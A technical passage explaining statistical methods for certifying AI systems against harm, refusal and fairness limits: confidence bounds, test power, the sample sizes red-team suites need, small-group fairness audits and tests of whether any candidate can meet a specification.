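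For each configuration, three methods searched for a threshold at which they could certify that the risk on answered inputs was within the target. Hoeffding's bound makes the same allowance for sampling error however much the losses vary. The empirical Bernstein bound makes a smaller allowance when the observed losses vary little, but adds a penalty for small samples. The betting method starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the next loss will be below α. If the true risk is α or more, the bets make no money on average, and the probability of ever reaching ten units is at most 10%. The method therefore certifies a threshold if it ends with ten units or more.

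| Task | Average loss | Smallest possible refusal rate at a 10% target | Configurations | Certified by Hoeffding | Certified by Bernstein | Certified by betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 0.46 | 40.0% | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Answering questions | 0.62 | 57.8% | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple choice | 0.42 | 35.6% | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Extracting data as JSON | 0.03 | 0% | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
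| All tasks | | | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

(The averages leave out the 72-billion-parameter model, which Kotte tested with only two of the scores.)

All three methods used the same answers, so the 29 configurations that betting certified and Hoeffding's bound did not are good evidence of an underpowered check. No certified system missed its target on the test data. When Kotte repeated the study with five different splits of the data, one configuration missed its target in one split.

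The clearest case is JSON extraction, where the model copies information from a document into labelled fields. The average loss is about 3%, so a typical model could answer everything and still meet a 5% target. Yet Hoeffding's bound certified none of the 22 configurations at that target, while betting certified 12. With only 360 calibration examples, Kotte's version of Hoeffding's bound has an allowance of 6.5 points, so it would have rejected even a model that made no mistakes.

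NQ Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, is the opposite case. The average loss is 0.80, so at a 10% target the system must decline at least 78% of questions. A tighter bound or more calibration data would not lower that minimum. If the specification also required the system to answer half the questions, these models would fail every time.

Most failures fall between these two cases, and the floor alone doesn't explain them. The floor limits how many inputs a system can answer, but a system can still pass with an average loss above the target if it declines enough of them. Kotte found 35 certified cases like this, and in all of them the system declined at least as much as the floor requires.

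With 10% of each data set used for calibration, betting certified 4.2% of configurations. This rose to 8.0% with 25%, 11.4% with 55% and 11.9% with 70%. The early gains show that a lack of evidence caused some of the failures. The last gain was small, which suggests that most of the remaining failures have another cause, such as a high average loss or a poor confidence score.

The search for a threshold may be a third cause. Kotte used the fixed-order version of Learn then Test, starting with the strictest threshold that left at least 20 answers and stopping at the first failure. At a 10% target, even if every answer is correct, a threshold can pass only if it leaves at least 150 answers with Hoeffding's bound, 71 with Bernstein's or 49 with betting. If the strictest threshold leaves 30 answers, it fails with all three methods, and the search stops before testing lower thresholds, which leave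 more answers and might pass. Kotte acknowledges that an unlucky early threshold can end the search. More data would not necessarily fix this, because the search could still start with a threshold that left too few answers. A developer could avoid the problem by starting at a threshold expected to leave several hundred answers.

Looser targets made more systems certifiable and changed which bound did best. At a 30% target, 42 of 179 configurations passed with Hoeffding's bound, 41 with betting and 35 with Bernstein's. At 40%, the figures were 57, 55 and 48. Bernstein's bound lost its advantage because losses varied more in the newly certifiable configurations, so its smaller allowance no longer made up for its penalty. No bound is always best, but a developer should choose one before seeing the results, because trying all three and keeping whichever passes would raise the probability of certifying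 an unsafe system above δ.

Average loss across tasks also fell with model size, from 49% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 36% for the 14-billion-parameter one. On CoNLL, the betting method could certify the 72-billion-parameter model at a 25% target, and at 30% the model no longer had to decline anything.

### When the inputs change

A threshold can also fail because the model receives harder inputs after calibration. Kotte calibrated systems on one data set and tested them on another, for example moving from news articles to social media posts. In all 16 tests, the average loss on the new data was between 0.40 and 0.84, so meeting a 10% target required the system to decline at least a third of inputs.

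With a fixed threshold, 14 of the 16 systems broke the target, and the other two refused almost every input. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each input, also failed in 14 tests, at all seven adjustment speeds. It counts a refusal as zero loss and steers the average loss over all inputs towards 10%, so if it answers half of them, the average loss on those answers can settle near 20%. The method worked when the data changed gradually, cutting violations from 15 of 25 configurations to one.

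A third method had no violations in the 16 tests, but only because it declined every input. It answers only when it can certify the risk, which requires checking whether the answers it withheld would have been correct. On easier data it met its targets while answering between 65% and 97% of inputs, so its refusals in the 16 tests were a response to hard data.

### Limits in the data and limits in the training

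The abstention floor applies to one model, so it cannot show whether a better-trained model would do better with the same inputs. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) address that question for fairness. They distinguish aleatoric discrimination, which is inherent in the data distribution, from epistemic discrimination, which comes from the developer's choices, such as the type of model or the training method.

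To separate the two, Wang and colleagues estimate a frontier, which is the highest accuracy any classifier could reach within given fairness limits, with unlimited data and computing power. A classifier's distance from the frontier measures its epistemic discrimination. Searching every possible classifier would be impractical, so they search tables of results instead. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, a table has eight numbers, which give the rate of each prediction for each group and true outcome.

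Not every table is achievable. If the inputs carried no information about people's groups or outcomes, any classifier would have to make the same predictions at the same rates for everyone. Wang and colleagues use results that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s to work out which tables the inputs allow:

1. Train a classifier to estimate the probability of each combination of group and outcome from a person's recorded data.
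2. Find the most accurate table that meets the fairness limits and any constraints found so far.
3. Search for a constraint that every achievable table satisfies but this one breaks.
4. Add that constraint and return to step 2, until the search finds no more or reaches a set number of rounds.

The constraints remove only tables that no classifier could produce, so the estimate starts too high and comes down. After one round, the estimated accuracy was close to 100% at every fairness limit. If the estimated probabilities are accurate, the result is an upper bound on the frontier whenever the process stops. Any trained classifier gives a lower bound.

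The two bounds can show whether a failed specification was feasible. Suppose it requires 85% accuracy within certain fairness limits. If the upper bound is 82%, no classifier using those inputs can meet the specification. If an existing method reaches 86%, the specification is feasible and the failed candidate was a poor choice. If the best existing method reaches 83% and the upper bound is 87%, the specification may or may not be feasible. This test is more realistic than the one Bell and colleagues ran, in which the solver knew everyone's true outcome.

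Wang and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS data and to Adult, a set of census records used to predict income. Two existing methods for training fair classifiers came very close to the upper bound on both datasets, so a new algorithm could improve on them only slightly. The researchers trained and tested on the same data to remove sampling error, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the frontier would be when estimated from a small sample.

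They then erased each recorded fact with a probability of 10% for white defendants and for men. For black defendants and for women, they raised that probability from 10% to 50% and then 70%. They filled the gaps with the most common value. As more facts went missing, the upper bound fell, and so did the accuracy that an existing fairness method could reach. The fairness limits require similar performance for both groups, so poor data about one group lowers the accuracy possible for everyone. Recovering the missing facts would raise the limit again, but a new training algorithm or more records with the same gaps would not.

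## How much evidence a pass requires

A developer can have a good model, choose it, and still see it fail because the test was too small. How often this happens depends on the test's size and the model's margin, and the developer can calculate it before running the test.

### What the check assumes

A statistical test starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the data would be unlikely if it were true. In a safety check, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is unsafe. With little data, the test cannot reject that hypothesis, so the candidate fails however good it is.

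Many audits start from the opposite assumption. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) compares an "optimist's" test, which presumes a system is fair, with a "pessimist's" test, which presumes it is unfair. Suppose a system must be right at least 70% of the time for every group. If it gets 5 out of 10 people right in some group, the optimist's upper bound on its accuracy is about 76%, so it passes. If it gets 8 out of 10 right, the pessimist's lower bound is about 59%, so it fails. With too little data, bad systems can pass the optimist's test and good ones can fail the pessimist's.

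The pessimist's formula also breaks down in very small groups. It estimates the sampling error from the observed accuracy, so if the system gets one person out of one right, the estimated error is zero and the system passes. Under the exact binomial bound, the system can't pass with fewer than nine people in the group, and with nine it must be right about all of them.

### Ruling out a 1% harm rate

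Suppose a developer wants to show, at 95% confidence, that a system gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time. The simplest check runs n independent trials and allows no harmful answers. A system with a harm rate of exactly 1% passes with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability is just over 5% for 298 trials and just under 5% for 299, so the check needs 299 trials.

A system with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes this check with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. Even a system at 0.1% passes only 74% of the time. To pass good systems more often, the developer has to allow some harmful answers and run more trials to compensate:

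| Trials | Harmful answers allowed | Passes if the true rate is 0.5% | Passes if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% | over 99% |
| 1,950 | 12 | 81% | over 99% |

In every row, a system with a harm rate of 1% passes at most 5% of the time. The rows differ only in how often good systems pass.

More trials help only if the number of harmful answers allowed also rises. If the developer doubled the first check to 598 trials and still allowed no harmful answers, the 0.5% system would pass 5% of the time instead of 22%.

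The developer also has to choose a row in advance. If the developer could extend a 299-trial test to 473 trials after seeing one harmful answer, because one is allowed at 473, a system at the 1% limit would have two chances to pass. It would pass about 7.6% of the time.

### The sample-size formula

For a limit L and a true harm rate p, this formula gives the approximate number of trials needed for 80% power at 95% confidence:

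n ≈ [1.645 √(L(1 − L)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))]² / (L − p)²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for 95% confidence and 80% power. With a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, the formula gives about 1,990 trials, close to the last row of the table.

As with Hoeffding's inequality, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of trials. With a limit of 5%, a model at 4% needs about 2,700 prompts, one at 4.5% needs about 11,400, and one at 4.9% needs about 290,000. A model at exactly 5% meets the requirement but passes the test only about 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. Setting the limit at the level the best model just reaches can therefore make the specification almost impossible to verify.

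In the earlier example, a model with a 4% harm rate needed about 15,000 prompts to pass under Hoeffding's inequality. That figure assumed that the observed harm rate would equal the true one. The observed rate is higher than the true rate about half the time, so 15,000 prompts give only about 50% power. Using the formula, the developer needs about 19,300 prompts for 80% power.

To use the formula, the developer has to guess p. They can base the guess on results from the data used to choose the candidate, although those results tend to make the chosen candidate look better than it is. If the guess is too low, the test will have less power than planned, but the guarantee against passing an unsafe model still holds.

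### Could any result have passed?

The quickest way to diagnose a failure is to recalculate the bound as if the candidate had made no mistakes. If it would still have failed, the failure gives the developer no information about the candidate.

The smallest test that a perfect record can pass depends heavily on the bound:

| Limit on the harm rate | Exact binomial bound | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
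| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 150 million |

With the exact bound, the minimum number of trials is roughly 3 divided by the limit, which statisticians call the rule of three. With Hoeffding's inequality, it is about 1.5 divided by the *square* of the limit, so making the limit ten times tighter requires a hundred times as many trials. This difference is the extreme case of the gap between bounds that Kotte measured on language-model tasks.

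Even when a test can pass a perfect record, a single error may be enough to fail it. In *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, Zhu and Chang (2026) studied a method that looks for faults in a simulated hotel-pricing agent by comparing records of its behaviour. They wanted to show that the method raised false alarms about no more than 20% of the agent's healthy components, and they had 20 components to test. With no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 13.9% and the method passes, but a single false alarm raises the bound to 21.6% and the method fails.

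The method passed because it raised no false alarms. But a method with a true false-alarm rate of 5%, a quarter of the limit, would have passed only 36% of the time. Zhu and Chang acknowledge this coarse resolution. A single false alarm would have been weak evidence that the method was unacceptable.

### Power calculated after a failure

Another common response to a failed test is to calculate its power assuming the observed rate is the true one. Some statistical software prints this figure, called observed power, automatically. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that it adds nothing to the original result, so it can't help tell an underpowered check from a bad candidate.

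Let z be the number of standard errors by which the observed harm rate beats the limit, and let Φ(x) be the share of the bell curve below x. Then:

p-value = 1 − Φ(z)

observed power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − z)

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the candidate were exactly at the limit. The p-value and the observed power both depend only on z, so anyone who knows one can calculate the other. For example, if z is 1.4, the p-value is 0.08 and the observed power is 40%.

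A candidate passes when z is above 1.645, the point at which observed power reaches 50%. Every failed check of this kind therefore has observed power below 50%, and a developer who relies on observed power will always conclude that the test was too small. Worse candidates have lower observed power. If a model gives harmful answers to 8% of 20,000 prompts and the limit is 5%, the observed power is practically zero. But the test was large enough, since with the exact bound it would almost always pass a model at 4%, and the model failed because it gave too many harmful answers.

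Hoenig and Heisey also reject a subtler calculation, in which the researcher works out how large an effect the test would probably have detected and concludes that the true effect must be smaller. In their example, a test for a nonzero effect gives an estimate of 2 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The interval includes 4, so the data are compatible with a true effect of 4, even though the test would have detected an effect that large 97% of the time. The power calculation wrongly rules out 4 because it doesn't take the observed estimate into account.

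Hoenig and Heisey therefore recommend the confidence interval. Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 prompts each, with a limit of 5% harmful answers, and both fail the check. The first gives 42 harmful answers, and the interval for its harm rate, with 5% error on each side, runs from about 3.2% to 5.4%. This failure could be due to a shortage of evidence, since the model may meet the limit and more data could settle whether it does. The second gives 70 harmful answers, and its interval runs from about 5.7% to 8.5%. That model very probably breaks the limit, and a larger test would only confirm it.

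The developer should also report the smallest margin the test could reliably detect, calculated from the sample size and the limit. With 1,000 prompts and a 5% limit, the check has 80% power for a model with a harm rate of about 3.4%, which is 1.6 points below the limit. Readers can use this margin to see which models with harm rates below the limit the test was likely to fail, but it isn't evidence about the tested model's harm rate because it doesn't depend on that model's results.

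### Negative trials in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how often inconclusive tests get mistaken for negative ones. Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues (1978), in *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size*, re-examined 71 clinical trials that reported no significant benefit from a treatment. In 67 of them, the risk of missing a true 25% improvement was greater than 10%, and in 50, the risk of missing a true 50% improvement was also greater than 10%. They concluded that many treatments labelled "no different from control" had not had a fair test.

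Their results also show why the interval is better than a power calculation. Only four of the 71 trials had at least 90% power to detect a 25% improvement, but the 90% confidence intervals excluded an improvement that large in 14 trials and left it possible in the other 57. Someone who looked only at power would have dismissed at least ten of the trials that had ruled out such an improvement.

The warning had little effect at first. In *Statistical Power, Sample Size, and Their Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Moher, Dulberg and Wells (1994) looked at 383 trials published in three leading journals between 1975 and 1990. Of the 70 negative trials whose power they could calculate, 16% had at least 80% power to detect a 25% difference, and 36% had that much power to detect a 50% difference. These percentages did not improve consistently over time. Reporting did improve, with 43% of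 the negative trials from 1990 giving a sample-size calculation, compared with none of those from 1975.

Moher and colleagues recommended that trials without an advance power calculation publish one afterwards, using a difference that would matter to patients. This avoids the circularity of observed power because the difference doesn't come from the results. Hoenig and Heisey would still object to treating high power as evidence of no effect. Here too, the confidence interval shows directly which effect sizes are compatible with the data.

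### Rare harms

Some requirements take too many trials to verify. By the rule of three, showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million answers takes about three million independent trials without a single instance. If a developer can run only 100,000, even a model that never does the harm cannot pass. The specification may be feasible, but a test of that size cannot show that a model meets it.

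*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, from July 2026, calculates how many prompts are needed in red-team evaluations, which use hostile prompts to try to draw harmful answers from a model. It covers eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. If a model's true harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. If the rate is 0.1%, a suite needs about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight has. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would give no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench 59% of the time.

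The paper also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p or that it is only a fraction r of p. A clean run of n prompts has probability (1 − p)ⁿ under the first hypothesis and (1 − rp)ⁿ under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which a clean run multiplies the odds of the higher rate. To bring that factor down to a chosen level τ, the number of prompts must be at least:

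n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

Suppose the lower harm rate is half the higher one and the aim is only to halve the odds. If the higher rate is 1%, the test needs 138 prompts by the exact formula. If it is 0.001%, the test needs 138,629. With a maximum of 100,000 prompts, a clean run can halve the odds only if the higher rate is at least about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Below that rate, according to the paper, no benchmark within the prompt limit can supply the required evidence.

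The arithmetic is sound, but the boundary depends on choices such as how far a clean run must cut the odds that the model has the higher harm rate. Halving the odds is a weak standard, because someone who begins with even odds would still think there was a one-in-three chance that the model had the higher rate. The paper derives a stricter standard from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If a regulator begins with even odds and considers deploying an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, a clean run must cut the odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%, so the boundary rises to roughly 1 in 11,000.

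The paper correctly finds that with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean run is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single harmful answer. But at those rates, both results favor a harm rate of 0.5% over 1%. A model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so a single one also suggests the lower rate. When the lower rate is half the higher one, a single harmful answer counts against the model only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%.

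A suite can also be large enough for a clean result to count as evidence and still be badly underpowered. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, a check for a harm rate below 1% can allow only one harmful answer, so a model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 27% of the time. With 2,100 prompts, the check could allow 13 harmful answers, and the same model would pass about 83% of the time. The paper's power figures are instead for detecting the difference between two models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, which takes about 3,700 prompts per model because both rates are uncertain.

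The audit does not rank the suites, as the paper acknowledges. The harm rates are assumptions, and only the number of items varies from suite to suite. The XSTest suite measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and the SafetyBench suite consists of multiple-choice questions.

### What counts as a trial

All these figures assume independent trials. Test suites often contain many variations on the same template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 274 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a 1% harm rate. The correction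 is approximate, but ignoring the correlation makes a clean run look more informative than it is.

In their study of the pricing agent, Zhu and Chang scheduled about 3.5 million simulated runs with planted faults, but they counted only the 20 components in the false-alarm check, because repeated runs of one component provide little evidence about the others.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, published in 2023. For four of the 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between about 0.3% and 3.1%. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses scored that way. The published figures therefore don't give the rate per response, which matters most to users because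 they receive individual responses.

More prompts of the same kind also can't show how a model behaves on other kinds. The paper compared prompts in AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with about 9,000 real messages from chatbot users. Prompts within the suites were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The messages came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the suites are unlike real attacks.

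For very rare harms, a more discriminating test may be more useful than a larger one. Suppose a skilled red team would succeed against 90% of models that had a dangerous ability and 10% of those that didn't. If the team fails against a model, the odds that the model has the ability fall ninefold. A passive benchmark comparing hypothetical harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds of the higher rate by as much. If the red team would also succeed against 85% of models without the ability, its failure would cut the odds by only a third. An attack's high success rate therefore doesn't show that its failure is reassuring.

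These success rates are invented. Measuring real ones is hard because the team has to try its methods on a model known to have the ability and on others known to lack it. A campaign also counts as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because each attempt builds on the last.

### Small groups of people

Requirements that cover many groups have the same problem even when the outcome is common, because each group may have only a few members in the data. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how extreme a group's results must be before an audit can show that an algorithm treats the group differently from everyone else. No result is extreme enough for the smallest groups, which they call a "no-power" zone.

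Suppose a system rejects half of all applicants. In a group of 10, it must reject at least 9 before the difference is statistically significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, even rejecting everyone in a group of fewer than 35 would not be statistically significant. At that rate, all 35 people in a group would be rejected by chance about 2.5% of the time, which is the cutoff in each direction for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

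Ferrara and colleagues take "fair" as the null hypothesis, so a system passes their test when a group is in the no-power zone. A safety check that requires evidence of fairness would fail the same system. To show with 95% confidence that a group's approval rate is within 5 points of an overall rate of 50%, a check needs about 270 people from the group, even if their observed rate is exactly 50%. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true rates are equal, it needs about 860.

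Himmelreich and colleagues calculate that a European audit covering a handful of protected characteristics could involve 2,592 groups. At 860 people per group, that audit would need more than two million people. Power also falls as the number of groups grows, because the system has to pass for all of them. If a perfectly fair system has an independent 80% chance of passing for each of 20 groups, it passes for all 20 about 1% of the time. To reach 80% power overall, each group's check needs almost 99% power.

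One proposed solution multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population, so that small groups with uncertain estimates count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the minorities that fairness rules are meant to protect. It can also reward a developer for not collecting data. If a system's accuracy is 70 points lower for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 points, which passes a 1-point limit. If the developer collects more data that raises the group's share to 2%, the weighted gap becomes 1.4 points and the system fails, although it treats the group no worse than before.

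*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), from November, shows the effect of group size in a controlled experiment. The researchers generated artificial data in which a model correctly identified 85% of the positives in a large reference group and 70% of those in smaller groups. They then counted how often a statistical test detected the same 15-point gap:

| Size of the group | Gap detected |
|---|---|
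| 5 | 9% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 120 | 95% |

The sizes refer roughly to the positives in the training data, and each group had several times as many members in total. In a related run of the experiment, the test reported a gap in about 7% of the groups that had none. The 9% warning rate for a real gap of 15 points with five positives is barely higher than that. The paper recommends treating a group without a significant gap as unresolved instead of fair.

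Treating every observed gap as real also causes problems. The same researchers trained models on German credit data, where the groups averaged about 16 people and the tests detected almost no significant gaps. A training method that ignored small, uncertain gaps predicted about as well as ordinary training. When the researchers removed that filter and increased the weight on fairness, predictions became about as good as a coin toss. A developer who saw this result might conclude that fairness and accuracy were incompatible on these data, when the model had mostly been adjusting to noise.

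### Verdicts close to the limit

When a result is close to the limit, even the way a computer rounds numbers can change whether a model passes. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran fairness audits on the same trained models and records at different numerical precisions. Some settings changed only the arithmetic, while others were reduced-precision versions that companies use to make models cheaper to run, which can also round the stored weights.

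Changing only the arithmetic altered some individual decisions but none of the 312 verdicts in the main tests. In an additional analysis that weighted people to represent the wider population, one gap rose from 4.999 points to 5.01, crossing the 5-point limit.

The reduced-precision versions changed more. A language model with 24 billion parameters failed an audit for sex differences at full precision, with gaps of 5.7 points in selection rates and 5.2 points in error rates. An 8-bit version passed, with gaps of 4.2 and 3.9 points, but it also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made the two versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version failed on selection rates. They conclude that the experiment does not show that the 8-bit version is fairer.

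Every pass-or-fail verdict that changed at the original decision thresholds had a confidence interval containing the limit. For a smaller language model and two types of conventional model, reducing the precision changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose intervals contained the limit and none of the other 43. These audits compared the estimated gap with the limit without allowing for sampling error, so they gave those 17 verdicts even though the data had never settled them.

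The verdict of an upper-bound check can flip the same way when the bound is very close to the limit. A developer who tests a model at full precision but deploys a compressed version has also tested a different system from the one people will use. Zhang and Chu propose that auditors declare the permitted numerical settings before scoring, then report how the verdict varies across those settings, separately from sampling uncertainty.

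## Testing from data whether any solution exists

A safety check judges one candidate, so even a check with high statistical power cannot show that a specification is impossible. Showing that requires a separate test that covers every candidate the developer could have chosen. When the requirements are exact equations and inequalities, a solver can determine whether any candidate meets them and provide a certificate as proof. When the developer has only noisy measurements of how well each candidate meets the requirements, the test has to be statistical.

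### Two hypotheses and three answers

Gangrade and colleagues set up the test as a choice between two hypotheses, that at least one option meets every requirement or that every option breaks at least one. Each option has a worst margin across the requirements, and the signal level, Γ, is the largest of these worst margins. Suppose model A is 2 points inside the limit on harm but 1 point outside the limit on needless refusals, while model B is half a point inside the harm limit and 1 point inside the refusal limit. Their worst margins are −1 and 0.5, so Γ is 0.5 and the specification is feasible. If only model A were available, Γ would be −1 and the specification would be infeasible. Γ is the smallest attainable violation, m, with its sign reversed. The sign of Γ determines whether the specification is feasible, and its size determines how much data the test needs.

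Because the developer has only estimates, there are three possible answers:

- The specification is feasible if some candidate's upper bound on its violation is at or below zero.
- It is infeasible if a lower bound on the smallest violation over all candidates is above zero.
- Otherwise the question is undecided.

An ordinary safety check can give only the first answer, and it returns the same failure for the other two. To get the second, the developer needs a test that starts from the opposite assumption, that a solution exists. Economists have such tests. In *Testing Inequalities Linear in Nuisance Parameters*, Cox, Shi and Shimizu (2025) test whether any values of some unknowns satisfy a set of linear inequalities whose coefficients are estimates. Rejecting the assumption is evidence of a conflict, but if the test doesn't reject it, a solution may or may not exist. The survey *Microeconometrics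 with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a related test, which rejects an economic model when the confidence set for its parameters is empty.

The lower bound must cover every candidate at once, because a single exception would make "infeasible" wrong. With a short list of models, the developer can test each one and answer "infeasible" only if every lower bound is above zero. But if the candidates are all the possible settings of a neural network's weights, the developer can't test them all and needs an assumption that connects them, so that results from a few limit what the rest could do.

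As in *Learn then Test*, a developer who tests 20 candidates needs a stricter confidence bound for each one, such as 99.75%, before answering "feasible", because an unacceptable candidate might otherwise pass by chance. Answering "infeasible" needs no such correction, because that answer is wrong only if some candidate is acceptable and its own lower bound is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time.

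Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured how much harder the correction for testing many rules makes it to certify one. They studied alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm, 71% of which were false, and looked for a rule that would silence false alarms while keeping genuine alarms below 5% of those silenced. With 885 candidate rules, they could certify a rule in only 1 of 15 runs. When they used separate data to choose a smaller set of candidates, they succeeded in 8 of 15. Adding candidates can never make a feasible specification infeasible, but it can make feasibility harder to prove. If none of the alarms a rule silences is genuine, it needs 59 silenced alarms to pass when tested alone, but 191 when it is one of 885 candidates.

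Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that a method like this may miss some of the safe settings. When it certifies nothing, the answer under the three-way rule is therefore "undecided".

### One good option or all the bad ones

A single good option proves that a specification is feasible, but proving it infeasible requires evidence against every option. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, calculated how much this matters when there is one requirement and a finite list of options. They assume that the tester can choose which option to measure next and stop at any time. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, then as the permitted error δ becomes very small, even the best method needs on average about:

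- 2 ln(1/δ) / Γ² measurements if the specification is feasible
- the sum of 2 ln(1/δ) / μ² over all options if it is infeasible, where μ is each option's distance from the threshold

At a δ of 5% and a distance of 0.1, confirming one good option takes about 600 measurements, and ruling out 20 bad ones takes about 12,000. If the good option's distance is only 0.01, confirming it takes about 60,000. For yes-or-no outcomes, the same calculation gives about 2,700 prompts to show that a model with a 4% harm rate is below a 5% limit, and about 60,000 to show that 20 models with 6% harm rates are all above it.

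The figures for the feasible case are too low because they leave out the measurements needed to find the good option. Gangrade and colleagues object that if only one of K options is good, the tester must measure the others to find it, so the number of measurements should grow with K. The formula omits this because it describes the limit as δ approaches zero, where confirming the option takes so much data that the search adds little to the total. At a δ of 5%, the search can be a large part of the total.

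The best way to divide the measurements also depends on whether a good option exists, which the tester doesn't yet know. If one does, nearly all the measurements should go to it. If none does, every option needs some, and those closest to the threshold need the most. Kaufmann and colleagues found that two standard methods each work well in only one of these cases. Their own method, Murphy Sampling, repeatedly draws a set of values for the options that fits the data and includes at least one good option, then measures whichever option is best in that draw. They proved that its division of measurements approaches the ideal in both cases. It also works when no option is good because it keeps measuring whichever one could still most plausibly be good, as a tester would to rule them all out.

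They also found a way to stop testing sooner when several models look good. If the average violation of three models is clearly below zero, at least one of them must meet the requirement, even if there is too little data to say which. This can prove that a specification is feasible before the developer has a model to deploy.

### Testing requirements separately

When there are several requirements, a developer must show that an option meets all of them to clear it, but a single violation is enough to rule it out. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) uses this difference in a method for finding the best-performing option that meets every requirement. Earlier methods measured everything about an option at the same time. The new method chooses which requirement to test, focusing on the one the option seems most likely to violate, and drops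 the option once the evidence of a violation is strong enough. If it drops every option for violating a requirement, it reports that none is feasible.

Suppose there are 20 options and five requirements, each test measures one requirement, and every relevant distance is 0.1. By the earlier formula, showing that one known option meets all five requirements takes about 3,000 measurements, or 600 for each requirement. Ruling out all 20 options takes about 12,000 measurements if the developer already knows which requirement each option breaks, and more otherwise.

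Cai and Kandasamy compared their method with simpler ones on simulated problems. When some options were unsafe and others merely performed badly, checking safety first took four times as many measurements as their method, and checking performance first took about three and a half times as many. They also used results from a trial of an arthritis drug, requiring that fewer than 50% of patients have any adverse event and fewer than 25% have an infection. The most effective dose, 300 mg, exceeded both limits. Only the 150 mg dose met them, with rates of 46.5% and 20.9%. If the first limit had been 45%, no dose would have qualified, although the 150 mg dose would have exceeded it by only 1.5 percentage points.

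Every method found the right option in these experiments, but every problem had a feasible option. The experiments therefore don't show how quickly the method recognises an infeasible problem, although a theorem in the paper limits how long this takes on average.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

All of these methods involve checking the results as they arrive and stopping when the answer is clear. An ordinary 95% bound doesn't allow this, because it is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. In the earlier example, extending a 299-trial test after one harmful answer raised the chance of passing a model at the limit from 5% to 7.6%. A tester who checked indefinitely would eventually pass almost any model at the limit.

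A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the probability that *all* of them contain the true value is at least 95%. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the intervals therefore remain valid however often the tester looks and whatever the reason for stopping. If the three-way rule uses a confidence sequence, a developer who gets "undecided" can collect more data and look again without starting over.

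An e-value is another way to express the same type of evidence. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as a gambler's winnings from betting that a hypothesis is false, as in the betting method from Kotte's study of language models. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a tester using an error rate of α can reject the hypothesis as soon as one unit of money has grown to 1/α, which is 20 units at 5%.

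To test feasibility with 20 options, the developer could place two bets on each option, one that makes money if the option seems safe and one that makes money if it seems unsafe. The developer would conclude "feasible" once any of the bets on safe reached 400 units, which is a threshold of 20 multiplied by 20 to correct for the number of options. The developer would conclude "infeasible" once every bet on unsafe had reached 20 units, even if at different times.

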